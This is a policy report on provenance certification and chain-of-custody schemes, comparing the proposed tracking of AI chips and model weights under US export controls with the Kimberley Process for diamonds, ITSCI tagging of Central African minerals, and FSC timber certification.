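# Provenance certification and tracing for AI chips and model weights

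## What a provenance certificate is and what it would have to prove about chips and model weights

Provenance certification attaches a checkable record of origin and custody to a good, so that a buyer or border official can refuse goods that lack one. Such schemes already cover diamonds, minerals, timber and medicines. Since the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, researchers and members of Congress have looked for ways to track those chips after sale. A related effort concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

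Suppose a data-centre operator wants to buy forty used servers from a reseller. Each holds eight Nvidia H100s, AI processors that nobody may ship to China without a US licence. The operator wants to know whether every sale since the factory was lawful, but the reseller can show only the invoice from its own purchase. An earlier owner may have exported the servers without a required licence or lied to a distributor about who would use them, and the servers would still look and run the same.

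Governments care about the answer because a country needs advanced chips to train and run the strongest AI systems, and the United States has tried to keep those chips from China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, moved to restrict China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military applications (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). BIS gave China's military modernisation, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses as its reasons for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China this September despite the controls. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI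 Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

These rules also determine what a useful record has to contain, and they keep changing. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), US licence requirements reached the A100 and H100 in August 2022, the A800 and H800 (versions that Nvidia had cut down for the Chinese market) in October 2023, and the H20 in April 2025. A sale of A800s to a company in Beijing could therefore be lawful in the summer of 2023 and unlawful without a licence a year later. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules somewhat by replacing a presumption of refusal for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also confirms that a company with its headquarters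 or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates. So the operator with the forty servers would need a list of past owners in which each entry also gives the chip, the date, the destination, the buyer's ultimate parent and any licence.

### The record and the claim

A good's provenance is where it came from and who has held it. The chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held it at each step. A certificate is a document or digital record in which an issuer vouches for a stated fact about the good. A registry is a database that lists each numbered item with its current holder and location. A used car has some form of each: the number stamped on the chassis, the record of service and past owners, the title document, and the state's vehicle register.

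The ISO standard *Chain of custody* (2020) reserves the word "certification" for statements by a third party who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the goods. A reseller's letter promising that its servers are clean may be true, but it is a signed declaration rather than a certificate, because the reseller is the supplier and gains from the sale.

ISO also separates features that a buyer could find by examining the product from features of its history that normally leave no mark, such as the absence of child labour. Lawful sale belongs to the second group. An H100 that crossed a border on forged papers computes as fast as one that crossed on real ones, so a laboratory test cannot replace the record. ISO warns that a chain of custody system does not by itself show the conditions behind a product, so even when the record is complete, someone still has to compare it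 with a requirement. For chips, that means checking each sale against the export rules in force on that day.

### Three ways to keep certified goods apart

Schemes differ in how closely the record stays tied to the physical goods. ISO defines five models, and ISEAL's *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions Guidance* (2025) added controlled blending and controlled mass balance to ISEAL's own list, but there are three basic approaches.

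Physical separation, the simplest model to understand, requires certified goods to be kept apart from uncertified ones. In the strict version, identity preservation, each lot is also kept apart from other certified lots, so a buyer can trace it to a single origin. The looser version, segregation, lets certified lots mix with each other. ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016) illustrates segregation with a trader who combines two certified lots of ten units into a stock of twenty and keeps ten uncertified units separate. A buyer of any of the twenty can truthfully say it came from a certified source, but may not know which one.

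Mass balance lets certified and uncertified material mix as long as the totals match. A mill that takes in one tonne of certified cocoa and two tonnes of ordinary cocoa may sell one tonne's worth as certified, after allowing for processing losses. It can have up to a year to balance its books. If the mill blends a single batch in recorded proportions, it can also label everything "contains 33% certified content", and that label will be true of each bar. Looser forms balance volumes across a whole site or a group of sites, and ISEAL acknowledges that an item sold under them may contain no certified material. The buyer can then claim only that an equivalent amount of certified material entered the system.

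Tradable credits, which ISO calls "book and claim", cut the connection between the claim and the goods altogether. A producer receives a credit for each unit made to the standard and may sell the credit to one party and the goods to another. The method suits electricity, because nobody can keep wind power apart from coal power on the same wires. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) gives this as its leading example, along with gas from several sources in a common pipeline. Whoever retires the credit can claim the use of that much renewable power, regardless of how the electricity they received was generated. The main danger is that two parties claim the same credit, so ISO requires the system to cancel credits once they are redeemed.

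Which approach is good enough depends on what the buyer wants. ISO distinguishes item-based expectations, which concern the thing delivered, from market-based ones, which concern the market as a whole. A market-based claim is enough for a chocolate company that wants more farmers to adopt better practices, because its money still reaches those farmers. Export control requires an item-based claim because it concerns where a particular chip is and who is using it.

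Suppose a distributor has 300 H100s with clean histories and 100 that it bought from smugglers. Under mass balance, it could attach its 300 clean records to any 300 of the 400 chips, so some smuggled chips could be sold with clean records. Credits would work even less well, because a laboratory in Shenzhen could buy a credit from a data centre in Ohio and declare its own chips lawful. Only strict physical separation, which tracks each item, would show an operator whether a particular chip has a clean history.

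Totals still have a use as an alarm. If certificates for more H100s are in circulation than Nvidia ever made, somebody is copying certificates.

ISEAL adds that nobody can restore the link between goods and claim once it is lost, so goods may move from a stricter chain-of-custody model to a looser one but not back. Chips have some advantage over cocoa because a maker can give each chip its own number. If the number is hard to fake, an inspector can use it years later to match the chip to its factory record. But the inspector can't determine who held the chip in between unless the holders recorded it at the time.

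### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia's annual report names most of the firms in the early part of the chain. The later part varies from order to order, since some large customers buy directly, but a long route looks like this:

| Stage | Who does the work | What happens to custody |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Nothing to hold yet; Nvidia has outside firms make its chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC or Samsung (the foundries) | The foundry holds the silicon wafers, each carrying many chips |
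| Packaging | TSMC and other packagers, using memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung | The chip passes to the packager, if that is a different firm |
| Assembly and testing | Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet | The chip passes to the contractor, which builds it into a finished product |
| Server making | Server manufacturers | First sale, out of the hands of Nvidia and its contractors |
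| Distribution | Distributors | Second sale |
| Resale | Resellers | Third sale |
| Use | The data centre | Fourth sale |

If that data centre later sells its servers to a used-equipment dealer, and the dealer resells them, the new owner is the buyer in the sixth sale. The operator with forty servers on offer is in roughly the same position, as a buyer several sales removed from the maker.

The upper half of the table has few names in it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes that a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication needs. These stages are chokepoints, where there are so few firms that someone could check or number every chip passing through, so starting a custody record would be fairly easy. Continuing the record is harder in the lower half, where there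 are many firms and none has to know the whole route. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling, and that because most of these chips are made outside the United States, American law enforcement has more difficulty detecting a diversion or intervening.

Even Nvidia relies partly on estimates to work out where its end customers are. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, it estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. This is an accounting figure, and Nvidia's sales staff may know much more about particular orders, but it shows that the recorded buyer is often not the firm that will run the chips.

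The government is no better informed. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has "no reliable way" of knowing where chips end up after the initial export. CNAS (2025), another think tank, proposed that exporters notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Under a licence granted in February 2026, one small flow of chips, H200s bound for approved Chinese customers, must first pass an inspection in the United States, though Nvidia had earned nothing from that programme when it published its annual report.

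### Weights

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs its tasks well, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Copying a file of model weights produces an identical file and leaves the original in place, so the developer has no missing file to notice. Sastry and colleagues describe trained models as "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's possession of a model takes nothing away from another's. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time, so a registry entry that puts it in Singapore is wrong if the chip is in Shenzhen.

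Much of the system described above therefore does not work for model weights. A chain of custody tracks an item as control passes from one holder to the next, but after weights are copied, both parties have them. Counting does not help either, because the number of copies is not fixed. A registry of authorised holders could be completely accurate while a thief ran the same model elsewhere.

A developer could still use a certificate for weights to vouch for something narrower, either that a file is the one it released, unaltered, or that a new model derives from certain earlier ones (its lineage). This would help a user who worries about tampering or licence terms, but it would not tell a government who else has the file. For open-weight models, which anyone may download, custody hardly matters and lineage is most of what remains to record. A model can also pick up abilities from another without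 any transfer of weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the other model's outputs.

### Where the views divide

People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether to build such records, and the disagreement comes down to four questions.

One technical question is whether a record can be tied to an item firmly enough that a smuggler cannot transfer a legitimate chip's record to an illicit one. A sticker on a server case fails because the boards inside can be removed. Regular physical inspection is better, as is having the chip prove its own identity, but each can fail in different ways. Model weights pose an equivalent problem because small changes to them produce a different file with nearly the same abilities.

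Diversion is the movement of lawfully sold goods to a forbidden place, user or use. Whether checks would catch enough of it depends largely on what counts as enough. Feldgoise thinks complete prevention is impossible and describes the aim as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings. A tracking scheme could meet that aim and still be judged a failure by a critic who expects it to stop all diversion.

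The third problem is cost. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, describes the cost of verifying where chips are as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the shortcomings of the available methods have had too little attention. The chip designer, the taxpayer or the customer has to pay for the servers, inspectors and paperwork. ISO notes that the complexity and cost of custody schemes in general can shut smaller companies and developing countries out of a market. A small cloud provider buying second-hand chips is less able to absorb these burdens than Microsoft is.

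The last question is what buyers can fairly be expected to do. The operator with the forty servers can question the reseller and read the invoice, but cannot force a distributor three sales back to show its records. BIS's guidance of May 2026 already makes some allowance for "bona fide" data-centre operators. How far that allowance should go depends on the answer to the first question, because it is hard to blame a buyer for not checking a record that nobody kept.

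## The Kimberley Process: how diamond certificates work and what they miss

Like AI chips, diamonds are hard to track because they are small, are worth a great deal for their weight, and pass through many hands before they reach the final buyer. Governments have certified rough (uncut) diamonds since 2003 under the Kimberley Process, which now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant. Its founders wanted to stop rebels from using diamonds to pay for wars in Sierra Leone, Angola and Liberia. The industry supported them partly because it feared a consumer boycott, according to Beevor's *A blunt tool for a delicate task* (2024), a study of the scheme's effects in the Central African Republic.

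### One parcel, from the mine to the shop

Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone has bought 300 carats of rough stones from small-scale diggers and has found a buyer in Antwerp. The Kimberley Process core document (2002, amended 2013) encourages but doesn't require governments to license diggers and make dealers keep sales records for five years. Any record of the stones' history up to this point is therefore only as reliable as Sierra Leone's own controls.

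To export the parcel, the dealer must declare to a government office that the parcel contains no conflict diamonds. Officials then validate a uniquely numbered certificate that gives the country of origin, the weight in carats, the value in dollars, the number of parcels, the exporter and importer, and the dates of issue and expiry. The stones travel in a tamper-resistant container with the certificate inside it or fixed to the outside. Individual stones have no numbers, so only the container's seal and the total weight and value link them to the certificate.

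The EU admits a parcel of rough diamonds only if it comes from a participating country, in a sealed container, with a valid certificate, according to *Rough diamonds*, a guide from Antwerp's diamond trade body, AWDC. Britain has a similar routine, and its customs officers may examine the stones and can seize a shipment whose seals are broken, according to the UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*. The importing country then sends the exporting country a confirmation with the certificate number, the weight and the names of the traders. If 300 carats left Freetown and 400 arrived in Antwerp, the two countries' records would not match.

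Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Because all the major producers and importers belong to it, a country removed from the scheme loses nearly all of its legal market. Participants publish import and export figures and certificate counts every quarter, and production figures twice a year. An analyst can compare one country's exports with another's imports, or with what its mines could plausibly yield, much as counting H100 certificates would expose copied ones. If the figures or other evidence suggest serious failings in a country, other participants can send a review mission, but only if that country consents.

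The Antwerp trader might next sell the stones to a factory in India, where more than 90% of the world's diamonds are cut and polished, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). That shipment needs a new certificate, but the stones no longer need one once the factory has polished them.

From there the trade relies on its own System of Warranties, under which every seller of rough or polished diamonds prints a guarantee on the invoice. According to the Kimberley Process's *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, the seller guarantees that the diamonds are conflict-free based on "personal knowledge and/or written guarantees" from the supplier. Each guarantee is a signed declaration that may rest entirely on the previous one, so if one seller lies, later sellers can repeat the false claim in good faith.

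Under the core document, independent auditors were expected to check companies' warranties. But in practice the scheme doesn't require companies to undergo independent audits or publish the results, according to *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS and several campaign groups.

### Whose violence counts

A Kimberley certificate has a narrow scope because the core document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. The document doesn't define "legitimate", and its definition of conflict diamonds leaves out violence by the government itself.

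This produced an odd result in the Central African Republic in the scheme's first year. François Bozizé's rebels had exploited diamonds before they took the capital in 2003, but once he became president they were no longer rebels, so their stones no longer counted as conflict diamonds. Participants suspended the country for two months and then readmitted it.

Marange, a diamond field in Zimbabwe, was a much bloodier case. The army took it over in November 2008 in an operation that killed at least 107 people, according to Human Rights Watch figures cited by Beevor, and soldiers then forced people, including children, to dig. The stones left the country with lawful certificates. After an outcry, Kimberley Process participants held up exports for a time, and in June 2010 they deadlocked over whether to approve the sale of millions of carats. Zimbabwe threatened to sell them anyway, as Omar reported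 in *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval* (2010).

*Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011) reports that the scheme's chair let Zimbabwe resume diamond exports in March 2011 over American objections. Participants accepted a new deal with Zimbabwe that November, although the army still controlled the field. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped found the scheme, left a month later.

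*Deconstructing the Kimberley Process*, by the industry's lobby, the World Diamond Council, praises participants for sometimes acting in episodes like this, when the violence did not clearly fit the definition. But they were improvising, and Zimbabwe could always reply that it had broken no rule. Better seals or harder-to-forge paper would not have helped, because the certificates were accurate. The same could happen with chips if the rule behind a certificate were badly written. For instance, a certificate that recorded only the country of delivery would allow a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

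Reformers have tried for years to widen the definition, but every participant must agree to a change. National Jeweler's *KP Again Can't Agree on Conflict, Eases Restrictions on CAR* reported that participants failed to agree at the 2019 plenary, the scheme's annual meeting. A more ambitious proposal also failed at the Dubai plenary in November 2025. It would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025).

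The parties disagree about who was to blame for the failure to expand the definition of conflict diamonds. The World Diamond Council blamed a few members for pushing the scheme into matters of state and national security that lay beyond its authority. The chair, Ahmed Bin Sulayem, complained that "a handful of states" had brought in a geopolitical dispute, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition*. The dispute was over Russia, which produces about a third of the world's diamonds. The EU wanted the definition to cover armed conflict and systematic violence by state actors as well, and regretted that participants could not even discuss Russia's diamond revenue, according to *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

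There is a reasonable argument for accepting a rule against only militias and mercenaries, since it would have covered many of the people who attack miners, and holding out for one that also covered armies produced nothing. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups as a non-voting observer, takes a harsher view in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025). It said that vetoes had come from all sides and accused many participants of objecting to violence only when states were not responsible for it. The incentives support this accusation, because governments hold all the votes and a definition that included state violence could one day close the market to their own diamonds.

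The latest attempt to redefine conflict diamonds ended in New Delhi on 4 December 2026, again without agreement. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, asked for "a decision on two words" at the start of the week and said at the end that the question was still open, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. Participants did adopt four administrative decisions, on the secretariat's funding, its 2027 budget, the succession of chairs and the choice of Armenia as next vice-chair, as IANS reported in *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). Ghana will take over the unresolved question when it becomes chair in 2027.

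Consensus has some benefits. It made it easier for governments to join, since none could be outvoted, and it helped block a proposal to let more districts of the Central African Republic export diamonds during the country's second, much longer suspension.

### Smuggle first, certify later

That second suspension is a fairer test of the scheme because it concerned rebels, the only group the definition covers. In March 2013 a coalition of armed groups called Séléka seized the capital, and its commanders later took over and taxed diamond mines. In May, participants suspended the country, which had legally exported 365,917 carats the year before.

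The stones kept moving. By 2015 a UN panel of experts estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats worth $24 million since the ban, as Max reported in *UN Panel Says Illegal Diamond Trafficking Still Financing CAR Conflict* (2015). Verbruggen (2021), in *Illicit diamond flows from the Central African Republic*, made a longer estimate by subtracting recorded exports from estimated production:

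| Period | Produced per year (carats) | Legally exported per year | Smuggled per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | about 359,000 | about 30,000 | about 329,000 |
| 2019–2020 | about 200,000 | about 35,000 | about 165,000 |

These figures add up to about 1.3 million smuggled carats over five years, a little more than the total Verbruggen gives. They are rough because researchers have to infer production from satellite images, field surveys and old records. One study estimated 2017 output at between 267,000 and 451,000 carats. Even its lowest estimate of smuggling that year, 172,000 carats, is several times the legal trade.

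A smuggled diamond is worth more with a certificate, and the simplest way to get one is to carry the diamond into a participating country and pass it off as local. Poor controls and corruption in Cameroon let diamonds from the Central African Republic into the legal supply chain this way, according to a Partnership Africa Canada investigation described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Conflict Diamonds from CAR Entering International Markets via Cameroon*.

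Belgian authorities caught one such shipment in Antwerp. It had come through Dubai with a certificate listing the Democratic Republic of the Congo as the country of origin. Investigators concluded that associates of Badica, a Central African buying house, had bought the stones in areas under Séléka control. The UN sanctioned Badica and its Belgian sister company in August 2015. A former member of the UN panel told Beevor that other companies were doing the same thing and Badica was the biggest. According to IPIS and its co-signatories, the Kimberley Process stopped only a handful of shipments over the years from the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire, the other country it has embargoed over conflict diamonds.

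Officials in an exporting country would find it hard to do much better. When a dealer arrives with a bag of stones, they need to know whether local diggers could have found them, which is close to guesswork in a country of small pits. The Central African Republic alone has an estimated 25,432 diamond-digging sites. Verbruggen calls it a paradox of the scheme that small-scale mining yields only about 15% of world production but needs the most policing and tends to be in countries with the least money for it. With AI chips, the hard part of tracing comes later in the supply chain, among resellers.

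Review visits should expose weak controls. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that others filed no annual reports. India's figures for 2026 are somewhat more encouraging, with six completed review reports and 54 annual reports. But at six visits a year, reviewing all 60 participants would take a decade.

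Smuggling alone does not lead to a country's removal from the Kimberley Process. From 2005, Venezuela habitually failed to issue certificates, and traders smuggled a large share of its diamonds into Guyana and sold them there. Since no rebels were involved, the stones were not conflict diamonds. Participants never suspended Venezuela, which withdrew voluntarily in 2008.

The embargo did not cause all of the smuggling in the Central African Republic. Experts who spoke to Beevor thought smugglers took 20% of output or less before 2013, though the World Bank put the share at 25% to 40%. The fighting then caused much of the damage to the legal trade. It drove out many of the Muslim buyers who had paid diggers' costs in advance and whose relationships had brought stones to the legal buying houses. The embargo made those networks harder to rebuild because little legal demand remained. Many diggers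 turned to gold, which was not under embargo and which armed groups could tax just as easily.

Participants let some south-western districts of the Central African Republic resume exports from 2015, and by 2022 the country was legally exporting 118,044 carats, about a third of the pre-embargo level. They lifted the rest of the embargo in November 2024. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) had reported that armed groups were still causing disturbances, though not systematically, in areas the government wanted reopened. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* describes the debate as largely political, with little attention to the evidence on security. Most of the room stood and cheered the decision, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. Since then, the scheme has not classified any diamonds as conflict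 diamonds.

### How much credit the scheme deserves

Defenders of the Kimberley Process can point to a large change since the 1990s. Beevor reports a widely cited claim that conflict diamonds fell from 4% of formal sales to 1%, and the Kimberley Process itself now puts them below 0.1% of world production. It also says that Sierra Leone's legal exports have grown a hundredfold since the country's war ended. Even the EU, which is frustrated with the scheme, told the UN General Assembly in April 2026 that the scheme had improved the lives of people who depend on diamonds (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026).

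The timing weakens the claim of cause and effect. Sierra Leone's war ended in 2002, a year before the scheme began, and peace would have revived legal mining with or without certificates. Later rebel movements have also relied less on diamonds from riverbeds and shallow pits than the rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone did. Some observers give the Kimberley Process part of the credit for that, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the wars ending. The percentages also depend on the definition of a conflict diamond, under which every carat from Marange counted as clean.

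The better evidence that certificates matter comes from the embargo on Central African diamonds, even though stones were still smuggled out. IPIS found that diggers received lower prices during the embargo because both legal and illegal traders marked the stones down for their risky origin. Lacking a certificate therefore reduced a stone's price, but diggers bore much of the loss, while armed groups kept earning from diamonds and moved into gold.

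### Mixed parcels and Russian stones

Reducing the trade in rebel diamonds does not help a buyer who wants to avoid Russian ones, because Russia is a Kimberley Process participant in good standing and exports its diamonds with valid certificates.

Certificates can also stop showing where diamonds came from once parcels are mixed. Suppose a trader in Dubai combines the 300 carats from Sierra Leone with 700 from Russia. The core document calls this a parcel of mixed origin and requires certificates to name the country of origin only for unmixed parcels. Import papers will give the United Arab Emirates as the "country of provenance", which in the scheme means only the last participant to export the shipment. Trading centres can issue mixed-origin certificates without limit.

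This is segregation, in ISEAL's terms, and it doesn't let a buyer find out which country the stones came from. Rubel & Ménasché's *How to define conflict diamonds?* reports that participants have since agreed to let exporters disclose the origins in a mixed parcel. Because disclosure is optional, it does little against sellers who want to hide where their stones came from.

In December 2023 the G7 countries agreed, outside the Kimberley Process, to ban direct imports of Russian gem diamonds from January 2024 and to start restricting Russian stones cut in other countries that March. They also planned a system for verifying the origin of rough stones. The restriction on stones cut elsewhere is much harder to enforce, because an importer has to know where a polished diamond was mined. Kimberley certificates cover only rough diamonds, and there is no scientific consensus on how to determine a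 diamond's origin by examining it. Importers therefore need a record that follows each diamond, or at least each single-origin batch, through sorting and cutting.

IPIS credits the sanctions with significant advances in the industry's tracing, and Rubel & Ménasché thinks much of the trade already relies more on tracing systems and private certification than on the Kimberley Process. The Kimberley Process itself lags behind. In November 2025 the EEAS statement still listed effective tracing of origins among the improvements the EU was working towards, and in New Delhi a year later participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia's diamonds.

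IPIS warns that now the Central African Republic can export diamonds again, Russian stones could enter the country and leave as Central African ones with genuine certificates. A sudden jump in exports would normally make analysts suspicious, but they expect one after an 11-year embargo.

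## Minerals, timber and medicines: three other ways to trace goods

Smugglers can pass off foreign ore as local, as they do with diamonds. But ore has to go through a smelter before anyone can use it, and there are few smelters, so the main check in mineral tracing is at the smelter. Timber schemes rely mostly on bookkeeping, and prescription medicines carry a unique number on every pack.

### Ore: tags at the mine, audits at the smelter

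Tin, tantalum and tungsten (the "3T" metals) come partly from hand-dug pits in eastern Congo and Rwanda. Miners dig tantalum as an ore called coltan, and electronics firms need the metal for capacitors, components that store charge. Since 2010 an industry scheme, the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), has tried to keep armed groups' ore out of this trade.

In Rwanda, a government agent is supposed to attach a numbered tag to each bag of ore that comes from an acceptable source. Traders take the bags to exporters in Kigali, who assemble cargoes for overseas buyers. Trucks then carry the ore to a port, usually Dar es Salaam, and most of it goes by ship to smelters in China, according to allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026). The smelter extracts the metal with heat and acid, and after that nobody can trace it to a particular bag.

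The smelter is therefore the last place where anyone can check the ore's origin. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises smelters to collect detailed information about where their ore came from and to undergo regular audits. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, runs the leading audit programme. Eight smelters processed most of the coltan that Rwanda exported between 2023 and September 2025, according to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026). In principle, eight sets of audits could cover the output of many small mines.

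The weak point is that a tag identifies only a bag, so anyone who gets hold of a tag can use it on a bag of other ore. Global Witness found signs of this well before the current war. Its *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) compared the volumes entering the scheme in two sectors of South Kivu, in eastern Congo, with officials' estimates of what the mines there could produce. It concluded that about 80% of the tagged ore in one sector and 90% in the other came from illicit sources in early 2021. Near Lubuhu, the tagged tin ore came to around 15 times the output of the two approved mines nearby, according to Global Witness' *The ITSCI laundromat*. ITSCI complained of a "lack of balance and evidence", according to Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*. The estimates of mine output were rough, but they would have to be very wrong to explain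 a 15-fold gap.

### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, in the Congolese province of North Kivu, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, an armed group that Rwanda's military backs, captured them in April 2024. It has since earned about $800,000 a month by taxing coltan production and trade, according to a UN estimate that Global Witness cites.

ITSCI had already halted tagging in the surrounding territory in December 2023, and halted it again in May 2024, which made the ore ineligible for trade. The ore went to Rwanda instead, where traders mixed it with local production and exported it, according to the UN Group of Experts' *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2025). Reuters reported in *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) that UN investigators regard this as the largest recorded contamination of the region's mineral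 supply chain.

The amount that crossed the border is uncertain. Reuters gave a minimum of 150 tonnes for 2024, while Global Witness cites a UN estimate of more than 120 tonnes a month between May and October 2024. The flow probably grew after M23 took the border city of Goma in January 2025. In the last week of March, nine trucks and three smaller vehicles loaded with Rubaya minerals crossed into Rwanda. The UN Group of Experts assumed 20 tons for each truck and 5 for each smaller vehicle, for a total of 195 tons that week.

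M23 also looted more than 500 tons of 3T minerals from exporters' warehouses, and videos show its fighters pulling tags off the bags. ITSCI quickly cancelled every tag and logbook linked to the stolen ore. This stopped anyone from reusing those tags, but it couldn't mark the ore itself, which went into Rwandan stocks like the rest.

Four traders who sold Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members told Global Witness that it then received ITSCI tags. One said that the exporting company in Kigali put the tags on. Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and get as many as he needed, and a third said he picked them up in a town on the Congolese side of the border. These smugglers' accounts are hard to verify, but trade figures offer a partial check. The figures below come from ITSCI or are calculated from the yearly changes it reports.

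| Rwandan coltan, in tonnes | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that ITSCI traced | 2,354 | 2,038 |
| Rwanda's official exports | about 2,400 | about 2,600 |
| Imports from Rwanda that other countries recorded | about 2,900 | 3,264 |

ITSCI points out in its defence that its own volumes fell in 2025 while the total rose, so its tags cannot account for the increase. That is a good answer for 2025, but the 2024 column is much less favourable to ITSCI. That year, when M23 took Rubaya, exports with ITSCI tags made up nearly all of Rwanda's official exports, so any Rubaya coltan that left Rwanda officially almost certainly had an ITSCI tag. Some may have left unofficially, which would help to explain why other countries recorded about 500 tonnes more than Rwanda did.

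ITSCI (2026) also denies that Rwandan officials can get unlimited tags. It says it issues tags every two weeks, based on how much each mine could plausibly produce. In 2025 it logged 184 incidents involving implausible volumes or misused tags, 44 of them high-risk, and by mid-2026 it had suspended six exporters. It objects that Global Witness named companies without linking any specific shipment to conflict financing.

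These checks find problems, but ITSCI has sometimes been slow to act on them. It admitted an exporter called Space Mining in 2024 although it estimated supply from three of the firm's four suppliers at well above their recorded production. It suspended the firm in October 2025. By then Space Mining had begun working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, which has also taken on another exporter that ITSCI suspended and is considering a third. Better Mining denies having tagged any conflict coltan. Even if that is true, competition between schemes lets exporters switch when one becomes strict.

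Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they have directly checked its origin and grade before export. ITSCI replies that Rwanda does mine coltan and that a blanket boycott would hurt mining communities. The embargo on Central African diamonds gives this argument some support, since much of the harm fell on diggers there. The risk to mining communities is a reason to improve the checks, but it doesn't show that the present ones work.

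### Why the smelter audits missed it

RMI's programme assessed all eight smelters in 2024 and 2025 and found them compliant. Global Witness has evidence that at least four of them probably processed Rubaya coltan linked to the war.

One reason is that each auditor sees only one smelter's purchases. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce ten tonnes a month but sells ten tonnes to each of three smelters in that month. Each auditor finds a purchase the mine could have supplied, even though its total sales are three times what it can produce. To detect the excess, the auditors would need to pool their figures, but smelters and auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine. When Global Witness asked ITSCI for data on individual mines, ITSCI refused, citing commercial confidentiality.

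RMI calls the criticism unfounded. It points out that ore can sit in a warehouse for a year or more before it reaches a smelter, so shipments from 2024 and 2025 may still be under assessment or may not come up for review until 2026. This delay could explain some of the clean results, but it also means smelters can turn suspect ore into metal long before an auditor checks the paperwork.

ITSCI says neither its tags nor RMI's audits certify minerals as conflict-free, and RMI's own standard has a disclaimer to that effect. Buyers often treat the tags and audits as if they did. Samsung, for example, told Global Witness it had no concerns about dealing with one of the Chinese smelters, and cited the smelter's RMI audit. In 2025 the EU recognised the programme under its conflict minerals law, so importers can rely on it to show they have met their duties. Nvidia and other companies report having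 the smelters in question in their supply chains.

A laboratory could check the ore itself. German scientists developed an "analytical fingerprint" that uses chemical composition to identify where 3T ore comes from. According to Global Witness, Rwanda questioned the method's reliability and repeatedly refused to use it, and nobody has yet applied it for its intended purpose. An ordinary test of metal content can also raise suspicion about where ore came from. A Kigali laboratory tested one sample before export and found over 41% tantalum, much more than Rwandan coltan usually contains.

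### Timber: certification by bookkeeping

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs one of the two largest certification schemes for wood. Independent auditors inspect forests against its standards and visit the sawmills, traders and manufacturers that want to sell the wood as certified. Each company chooses and pays its own audit firm. Companies may keep certified wood separate or use a credit account, a form of the mass balance described earlier.

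A sawmill might buy 100 cubic metres of certified logs and 300 cubic metres of what FSC calls "controlled wood", which lacks full certification but has passed a lighter check. If half of each log ends up as boards, the mill produces 200 cubic metres of boards and gets credit for 50. It may sell any 50 of the 200 as certified under FSC's "Mix" label, so at this stage the volume sold as certified matches the volume that came from certified logs.

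A dishonest mill can sell the same 50 cubic metres of certified timber twice, once to a furniture maker in Poland and once to a flooring company in Germany. Both invoices carry the mill's genuine certificate number, so both buyers pass their own audits. The mill's auditor visits about once a year and looks at the books the mill provides, which leave out the German sale. To find the fraud, someone would have to compare the mill's declared sales with its customers' declared purchases.

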